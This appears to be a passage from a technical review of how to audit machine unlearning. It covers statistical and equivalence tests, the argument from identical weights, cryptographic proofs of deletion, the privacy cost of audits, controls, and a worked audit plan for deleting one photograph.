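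The user needs much less evidence to show only that the model has changed, because an unchanged model would normally repeat its earlier correct answers. But a changed model hasn't necessarily lost the influence of the deleted data. A model retrained without the altered pictures should still classify most of the targets correctly, so the test would fail to confirm the most thorough form of deletion. The wrong answers it detects are a way in which the model differs from a retrained one.

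Wang and colleagues therefore limit the method to approximate unlearning. The user also needs the model's gradients, or a way to estimate them, and has to know which unlearning procedure the provider will use. On CIFAR-10, the method took about 4 seconds, compared with 613 seconds for a method that marked data before training. The experiments deleted between 0.6% and 5% of the training data, so they don't show whether altering a single picture would have enough effect.

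### The argument from identical weights

Thudi and colleagues argue that even inspecting the weights would not verify the deletion, because training with or without the deleted point can produce the same weights. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch, so a single example has little effect when the batch is large. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of 1,000, swapping one example for another changes the weights in that step by only 0.00001 times the difference between the two examples' gradients.

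Thudi and colleagues extend this to whole batches. If σ² is the total variance of the updates from single examples, the chance that a random batch of size b gives an update more than ε from the average is at most σ²/(bε²). Large batches therefore tend to produce similar updates, and a batch without the deleted point can often replace one that contained it.

A training log records the weights and the batch used at each step. An auditor can check the log by repeating the steps, but has to tolerate small differences because different hardware rounds numbers differently. For a small digit classifier with batches of 1,000, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that reproduced individual steps to within about 0.000001. A log that passes this check therefore doesn't prove that the provider left the deleted point out, because the logged batches may not be the ones used in training.

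The experiments matched single steps, each starting from the recorded weights. If someone trained on the substitute batches from the beginning, the small errors could grow, as they did in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, and the final weights might be quite different. But exact matches can occur, for example when rounded cluster centers stay the same after a deletion, as Ginart and colleagues' often do, or when the training data contains two identical copies of a photograph.

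Two datasets can produce the same weights with different probabilities. For example, two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance can produce all the same weights, but if their means are four standard deviations apart (d = 4), a test at α = 0.05 detects an original model 99% of the time. Statistical evidence is therefore still possible, even though the argument rules out a proof based on one set of weights.

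Thudi and colleagues argue that a provider could choose batches so that training without the point gives the same distribution of weights as training with it, leaving no difference for a comparison of distributions to detect. But this would be an unusual training algorithm, designed to imitate the effect of the missing point. Once the provider and auditor agree on an algorithm, including how it draws batches, the distribution of retrained models is fixed. Anyone who can rerun the provider's procedure can then test whether its results match that distribution.

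This fits the paper's conclusion that unlearning is well defined only for a specified algorithm, but it doesn't help an outsider who has one model and can't rerun anything.

### An unknown training history

An outsider who knows the unlearning algorithm may still be unable to verify a deletion claim without knowing how the provider trained the original model. Yu and colleagues proved that unlearning by gradient ascent can greatly amplify differences between models trained on the same data in different orders.

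Suppose the model predicts θ for a deleted example whose recorded value is y, and the loss is (θ − y)². Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 replaces θ with θ + 0.1(θ − y). If two training orders lead to starting values of 1.00 and 1.01, every step multiplies the gap between them by 1.1, whatever y is. After 50 steps the gap is about 1.17, so no single retrained prediction can be close to both. The theorem covers linear models with many weights and applies even when the forget set contains only one example.

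Yu and colleagues conclude that, for models trained in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: matching retraining, working without knowledge of the training history, and using only gradients from the forget set. If a method uses only those gradients, good results on one model are weak evidence that it will work on another with a different training history.

Training history can also affect outputs that an outsider might not think to check. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with one refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained the model in six different orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the compliant wordings. That wording became less likely in all six cases, so an outsider who checked only that wording would have judged every deletion successful.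 In two cases, though, the other compliant wording also became less likely.

Yu and colleagues call the broader effect "deep" forgetting and consider it desirable for safety. But it is probably a worse result by the retraining standard, because the second wording was in the remaining data and a retrained model would have learned it.

### Proving which computation took place

An outsider could ask the provider to prove which computation it ran, instead of looking for traces in the model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues) gives a cryptographic definition of such a proof and a protocol that meets that definition.

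The provider and users first agree on algorithms for initializing, training and unlearning the model. A seed fixes all the random choices. After every update, the provider publishes hashes of the model, of the list of training records and of the list of deleted records. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Finding two inputs with the same hash is practically impossible, so the provider can't later substitute a different model or list.

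The provider publishes a SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that it carried out a computation correctly. Users can check it without repeating the computation. After a deletion, the proof shows that the provider applied the agreed unlearning algorithm and moved the record from the training list to the deleted list. The user gets a separate proof that their own record is on the deleted list. With every later training update, the provider must prove that no deleted record has returned to the training list.

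With this kind of proof, the choice of training seed can't cause a false alarm, so the auditor doesn't need to choose a significance level. If the hash function and the SNARK are secure, a provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false proof accepted, though this guarantee has limits.

| What the proofs establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The agreed algorithm produced the model | Whether that algorithm removes the record's influence |
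| The user's record is not on the training list | Whether another user supplied the same photograph |
| The record does not return in later updates | Whether enough honest users, or a trusted auditor, check every update |
| The published hash belongs to this model | Whether the provider uses this model to answer queries |

Closing the last gap requires a separate proof each time the model answers a query. The first gap matters most for statistical testing. If the agreed algorithm is full retraining, proving that the provider ran it also shows that the record's influence is gone. But amnesiac unlearning, one of the algorithms that Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented, subtracts only the updates that came directly from the deleted record. Those updates also affected later training steps, so some influence can remain. Researchers would still need to test the algorithm by comparing the models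 it produces with retrained models.

Thudi and colleagues also recommend verifiable computation, but warn that proving a computation doesn't prove where its data came from. Fixing the seed in advance stops the provider from choosing each batch freely, but an auditor may still need evidence about the source of the records. Eisenhofer and colleagues have tested their protocol only on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks.

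### The privacy cost of an audit

Auditing a model by querying it can reveal information about people who never asked for deletion. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) notes that a dishonest provider can mislead checks based on outputs, but its main result concerns an auditor who follows the rules while also trying to learn about the remaining data.

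Suppose a provider makes only half of the change its unlearning procedure calls for. To detect this, the auditor needs queries whose answers depend on the remaining influence of the deleted photograph. Those answers will also depend on other training examples that affect the weights similarly, such as another photograph of the same dog, so the auditor can learn something about whether the second photograph was in the training data.

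For models with a convex loss, Tang and colleagues derive the lower bound

leak ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − FPR − FNR) − error terms.

FPR and FNR are the audit's own error rates. The leak is how far the auditor's true positive rate can exceed their false positive rate when guessing whether the second photograph was in the training data. The number κ is larger when the gradients of the second photograph and the deleted data are more closely aligned. If κ is 0.2 and FPR and FNR are both 5%, the leak is at least 0.18 minus the error terms.

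In the simulations, κ was close to zero for most remaining examples but high for a few. It was also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deleted examples, so an audit of a small deletion reveals more about other people's data relative to the audit's statistical power.

Tang and colleagues emphasize that as the dataset grows while the number of queries and the noise in the answers stay fixed, the effect of any one example on the outputs shrinks toward zero, and so does the leak. The theorem therefore doesn't show that audits of models trained on very large datasets must reveal a fixed amount of information about anyone.

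The simulations are better evidence. With logistic regression on a small artificial dataset, the leak was consistently above min(κ, 1) · (1 − FPR − FNR). Neural networks trained on purchase records and CIFAR-10 showed a similar but less regular pattern after deletions of 1,000 and 500 examples.

In the logistic regression simulations, making more queries, like reducing the noise in the answers, made the audit more accurate but also increased the leak. An auditor could avoid this by choosing queries whose answers don't depend on any of the remaining examples, but would have to know those examples to find such queries.

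## What a test that finds no trace can establish

An audit may find no significant difference between unlearned and retrained models because the unlearning worked, because the deleted point never had a detectable effect, because the auditor tested too few models, or because the test statistic is insensitive to the trace that remains. The auditor can't tell which of these explanations applies from a p-value above α.

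A non-significant result does not establish that there is no effect, but researchers often treat it as if it did. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in a psychology journal that contained the words "no effect". Almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

### Why a test may find nothing

A test on too few models can easily miss a real trace. Suppose unlearning leaves a difference of d = 0.5, and a researcher compares ten unlearned models with ten retrained ones at α = 0.05. Even if the researcher knows the noise level and the direction of the shift, the test will detect the trace only 30% of the time.

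A deleted point may have little effect because similar points remain in the training data. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) studied single deletions from artificial datasets containing families of similar records. They measured the retrained model's loss on the deleted record, relative to the original model's ordinary test error. The median was 0.326 when the deleted record had no similar records in the data and 0.041 when one remained. They also proved that, for certain well-behaved losses, deleting one of n records changes a prediction by at most a constant divided by n. The original model may therefore already closely match the retrained ones, so they recommended including it in every comparison.

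A low loss after retraining doesn't prove that the record had little effect. Suppose the correct value is 2.0. One model predicts 2.0 before deletion and 1.9 after it, while another predicts 1.7 both times. The first model has the lower loss after deletion, even though only its prediction changed. Polat and colleagues found this pattern when they compared two ways of fitting real data on crystals. The one with lower losses after retraining also had the larger change in prediction for more than half of the deleted records.

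A statistic can also be insensitive to a large trace. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, deleted whole classes of pictures, a much larger change than deleting one point. They tested whether a simple classifier, given five examples of the deleted class, could still recognize that class from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 93.2% of the time with unlearned models and 41.5% with retrained ones. On CIFAR-100, the figure was 25.5% for both. But an untrained network scored 22.4% on CIFAR-100, so the match is weak evidence that unlearning worked, and Habbati and colleagues warn against reading it as success.

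### A stricter α makes a "no trace" result easier to get

Lowering α makes it easier to establish that a test found no trace, whereas it normally makes a claim harder to establish. Suppose a provider did nothing to remove the point's influence and d is 2. The best test on its model would find no significant trace 36% of the time at α = 0.05, 63% at α = 0.01 and 86% at α = 0.001.

A provider who chooses α after seeing the p-value can often determine the test's result. In the dog photograph example, the p-value was 0.021, so a provider could choose α = 0.01 and report that the test found no significant trace, although the model would fail at α = 0.05.

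With ten models on each side and an effect size of d = 0.5, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the test's power from 30% to 2%. Fixing α in advance prevents this, but a provider who chooses the number of models or the statistic could still reduce power by using fewer models or a noisier statistic.

### Deleting a year of market data

A large experiment on financial forecasting shows that even an exact deletion can leave little to detect. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) considers a company whose license to use a year of data expires. The models in the experiment predicted which stocks in the S&P 500 index would have the most volatile prices over the next five trading days.

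Ye trained 3,200 pairs of models. In each pair, one model was trained on all the data and the other was retrained with the same seed but without the deleted data. Each combination of model type, training period, deleted year and definition of deletion had ten seeds. For some extra pairs, Ye deleted randomly chosen data instead of a year's data.

For each combination, Ye measured the separation between the two groups as the difference in their average loss on the deleted year, divided by the standard deviation across seeds. This estimates d for that loss. Under the main definition of deletion, the separation ranged from −0.4 to 14.0 across 100 combinations and was below 2 in 17% of them. The −0.4 could easily be chance, since ten models per group give a standard error of about 0.45 when the true separation is zero.

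A separation of 2 is easy to detect by comparing ten models with ten others. But an auditor with only one released model would have 64% power at α = 0.05.

None of the retrained models had used the deleted year, so overlap between the groups couldn't mean that deletion had failed. In one case, a model that had never trained on 2020, the year of the COVID market crisis, ranked that year's stocks almost as well as one that had, with correlations to the true rankings of 0.51 and 0.55. Ye concludes that a null result is inconclusive because it can mean either that deletion succeeded and the model had memorized little beforehand, or that deletion failed.

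Ye also compared losses on individual training windows, each containing 64 days of one stock's history and the five days to be predicted. Ye measured how often the model trained on a window had a lower loss on it than its retrained partner. Chance would give 0.5, and the highest rate for any combination was 0.69. For two independent bell curves with the same spread, that rate would correspond to d = 0.7, which gives 17% power at α = 0.05.

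A large number of windows can make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the windows are not independent. About 480 stocks share the same market conditions each day, and windows on nearby dates overlap. Treating the windows as independent inflated the t-statistics (each a difference divided by its standard error) by a median factor of 1.9. Inflation of that size would turn a t-statistic of 1.2 into 2.3 and a two-sided p-value of 0.23 into 0.02.

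Deleting a year removed about a quarter of the training windows, and even the window-level comparison used models with the whole year deleted. Deleting one window would probably leave much less to detect. When Ye deleted as many windows at random as the year contained, the loss on the deleted windows hardly changed, which suggests that even a large deletion can leave little trace when similar data remain.

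### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim that any remaining difference is small, an auditor can make "the difference is too large" the null hypothesis. This is called equivalence testing. Let D be the true difference between the average scores of unlearned and retrained models, in standard deviations, and let m be the largest acceptable difference, or margin. The auditor tests two null hypotheses:

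D ≤ −m and D ≥ m.

Rejecting both null hypotheses supports the conclusion that D lies between −m and m. The auditor needs both tests because unlearning can overshoot and push D past zero. With α = 0.05 for each test, running both is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −m and m.

The number of models needed on each side is approximately

n = 2(z_α + z_(β/2))²/m²,

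where β is 1 minus the power and z_q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. Lakens gives these results for 80% power when the true difference is zero.

| Margin, in standard deviations | Models per side at α = 0.05 | Models per side at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 | 105 |
| 0.2 | 429 | 651 |
| 0.1 | 1,713 | 2,604 |

In an equivalence test, using a stricter α or testing fewer models makes the provider's claim harder to establish. With a margin of 0.5 standard deviations and α = 0.05, a test of fewer than 22 models per side can't establish equivalence even if the two averages are identical. Testing a single released model can't establish it either, because that model's score could easily be more than one standard deviation from the average.

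The formula assumes that unlearning matches retraining exactly on the chosen statistic. If the true difference is 0.25 and the margin is 0.5, the auditor needs about 198 models per side instead of 69.

If the margin is in percentage points, the number of models needed also depends on how noisy the unlearning method is. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) calculated how many original models researchers would need to estimate accuracy on a deleted class to within half a percentage point. The average was 45 for the Bad Teacher method and 736 for UNSIR.

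A study can combine an equivalence test with an ordinary test for a difference. The next table uses a margin of 0.5 and α = 0.05, and the ordinary test is two-sided.

| Observed difference | Models per side | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | 69 | No | Not established |
| 0.6 | 69 | Yes | Not established |
| 0.1 | 1,713 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the models differ detectably, but by less than the margin. In the second row, the data are too noisy to establish either a difference or equivalence. Habbati and colleagues had this problem when they compared versions of an unlearning method on CIFAR-100. The average differences were mostly below 2 percentage points and their margin was 5, but results varied so much between classes that most comparisons established neither. They estimated they would need about 40 classes instead of ten.

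A failed equivalence test leaves open whether two models differ. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearning made language models write as they had before fine-tuning, using a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the comparisons established equivalence, and the paper describes equivalence as "rejected". But for one measure of narrative voice in Dutch, the averages were 1.0 and 0.979, a difference well within the margin. In that case the test only failed to establish equivalence, which may only reflect a small or noisy sample.

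### Who sets the margin

A provider benefits from a wide margin, so the user or a regulator should set it before anyone sees the results. They could choose it by asking how well someone with a single released model could detect a difference of that size. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, a margin of 0.5 limits that person's power to 13% at α = 0.05, and a margin of 1 limits it to 26%.

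When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their resources let them detect reliably. In an audit, this would reward a provider for training fewer models, because the margin would be wider. With ten models per side, the margin would be about 1.3 standard deviations, and someone testing a single model would detect a difference that large 37% of the time.

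Habbati and colleagues based their margin of 5 percentage points on variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points. This margin may be reasonable for their purpose of testing whether the choice of weights to update affected unlearning. It would be generous as a limit on what remains after deletion, because it is 1.25 to 1.7 times the standard deviation.

Gulati and Wunder accept AUCs between 0.45 and 0.55 as close enough to chance. They describe this range as an engineering tolerance, not an equivalence test, and say that their three training runs can't establish equivalence.

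The margin must also be smaller than the deleted point's original effect. Suppose that effect is d = 0.1, the margin is 0.5, and an auditor tests 69 models per side. A provider that did nothing would pass 73% of the time, compared with 80% for one that retrained perfectly. Passing would show that the difference from retraining is within the margin, but not that the provider removed anything.

The three-sample test used by Ribero and colleagues partly avoids this problem by checking whether unlearned models are closer to retrained models or to original ones. In the simplest case, this sets the margin at half the original effect. But if that effect is d = 0.1, the margin is 0.05, and an equivalence test would need about 6,850 models in each group.

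### Equivalence on one statistic

An equivalence test supports a conclusion only about the statistic it uses. In Habbati and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the unlearned models never predicted the deleted class, but that class was much easier to recognize from their internal features than from those of retrained models. A test that checked only predictions would have missed this difference.

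Comparing averages can also hide differences between individual models. At one strength of gradient ascent, Gulati and Wunder's three unlearned models met two of the criteria on average. The first required loss to rise enough on the deleted documents without changing much on the others, and the second required the model to remain useful. Only one of the three models met both criteria individually.

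If a claim covers five statistics, all five equivalence tests must succeed. The risk of a false assurance stays at or below α without a Bonferroni correction, but power falls. Five independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only 33% of the time.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a case where the trace is known to be present. If the test doesn't detect it there, a null result elsewhere provides very little evidence that the trace is absent. A negative control is a case where the trace is known to be absent, and a test that often reports a trace there is unreliable too.

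In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) used both kinds of control with language models that had learned invented facts. Their screening test rejected models that still held the facts in all 45 cases and accepted models that had never learned them in 44 of 45. They also checked a certificate with a fixed threshold for how well a model should remember the facts it was supposed to keep. Models that had learned those facts and never undergone unlearning failed to meet the threshold in 41 of 45 cases, so the threshold was clearly wrong.

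A control can also show that a plausible test measures the wrong thing. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize the same person or vehicle in different camera views. Each model had extra weights that held information learned from the deleted images, so it served as a positive control when those weights were switched on. On one test of internal features, this control scored as less exposed than a model retrained without the images, so the researchers dropped the test.

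A test that detects its positive control can still miss a weak trace. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues' main test scored 0.94 on the positive control with all 376 deleted people and 0.93 with only five, where 0.5 is chance. But for the model with the extra weights switched off, the margin of error grew from 0.022 to 0.153. They conclude that a null result for five people "is not evidence of anything".

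The researchers also deliberately left some people's images in the training data. When they kept 2% of the people who should have been deleted, the overall scores missed the violation, but ranking people individually put all 14 of them among the 15 most suspicious out of 676. The overall scores detected the violation only when 5% remained.

Controls can also show how small an effect a test can detect. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) examined whether internal measurements can match networks that will respond similarly to further training. After a null result, Truong added an artificial signal of increasing strength and repeated the analysis. The test detected the signal reliably once it reached 0.710, while the corresponding signal in the real data was 0.092. The null result is therefore evidence against a signal of 0.710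 or more, but the test could easily have missed one as weak as 0.092.

For one deleted point, the best positive control is usually a set of original models that trained on that point. Naderloui and colleagues test strongly memorized examples because random ones mostly show the average case. This is a good way to find weaknesses in an unlearning procedure, but detecting a trace of such an example doesn't prove that the test could detect one of an ordinary photograph. A lower bound of zero on ε, like some of those in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, is also a null result and needs a positive control too.

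### An audit plan for one photograph

Suppose a provider lets an auditor rerun its training and unlearning code to check the deletion of the dog photograph. A pilot study suggests that d was originally 1. Before the main audit, the auditor and a regulator agree on this plan.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the unlearning procedure bring the average score for this photograph close enough to retraining? |
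| Reference procedure | Retraining without the photograph, using the provider's code and settings and a new seed for each run |
| Statistic | The logit-scaled probability of "dog" for this photograph |
| Margin | 0.5 standard deviations in either direction |
| α | 0.05 for each one-sided test |
| Power | 94% if the true difference is zero, 88% if it is 0.1 |
| Models | 100 original, 100 unlearned (one from each original), 100 retrained for reference and 100 retrained as a negative control |

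This takes 300 training runs and 100 unlearning runs. Each image classifier in Lanyon and colleagues' experiments took roughly 1,000 seconds to train, so the 300 training runs would take about 80 hours on similar hardware.

The auditor compares the original models, the unlearned models and the negative control each with the reference models, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for each difference. With 100 models per group, each interval extends about 0.23 standard deviations either side of the observed difference. An observed difference below 0.27 therefore establishes equivalence, one above 0.73 shows that the true difference exceeds the margin of 0.5, and anything in between is inconclusive. If the true difference is 0.85, the audit has an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the margin, and the auditor should report this 0.85 figure with the result.

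The auditor checks the controls first. The negative control should fall within the margin, and the original models should fall outside it. If d is really 1, the original models will fall outside it 97% of the time.

| Result | Sentence the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| The negative control's interval is not entirely within the margin | "The retrained models did not agree closely enough for this audit to reach a conclusion." |
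| The original models' interval is entirely within the margin | "The photograph changed the average score by less than 0.5 standard deviations before unlearning, so this audit cannot show whether the procedure removed its influence." |
| The original models' interval crosses the edge of the margin | "This audit did not establish that it could detect a model from which nothing had been removed." |
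| Both controls work and the unlearned models' interval is entirely within the margin | "In this training setup, the procedure brings the average score for this photograph to within 0.5 standard deviations of retraining, and leaving the model unchanged does not." |
| Both controls work and the unlearned models' interval is entirely outside the margin | "After unlearning, the average score for this photograph still differs from retraining by more than 0.5 standard deviations." |
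| Both controls work and the unlearned models' interval crosses the edge of the margin | "This audit did not determine whether unlearning brings the average score to within 0.5 standard deviations of retraining." |

These sentences are about the procedure. To apply them to the released model, the auditor also needs evidence, such as a cryptographic proof, that the provider used this procedure to produce it.

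Suppose the average scores are 0.55 for the reference models, 0.50 for the negative control, 1.52 for the original models and 0.68 for the unlearned models, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Both controls work. The unlearned models differ from the reference models by 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.36, so the auditor can write that the procedure brings the score within 0.5 standard deviations of retraining. With only 20 models per group, the same difference would have an interval from −0.39 to 0.65. An ordinary test would still show no significant difference, but the auditor could not claim equivalence because the interval extends past 0.5.
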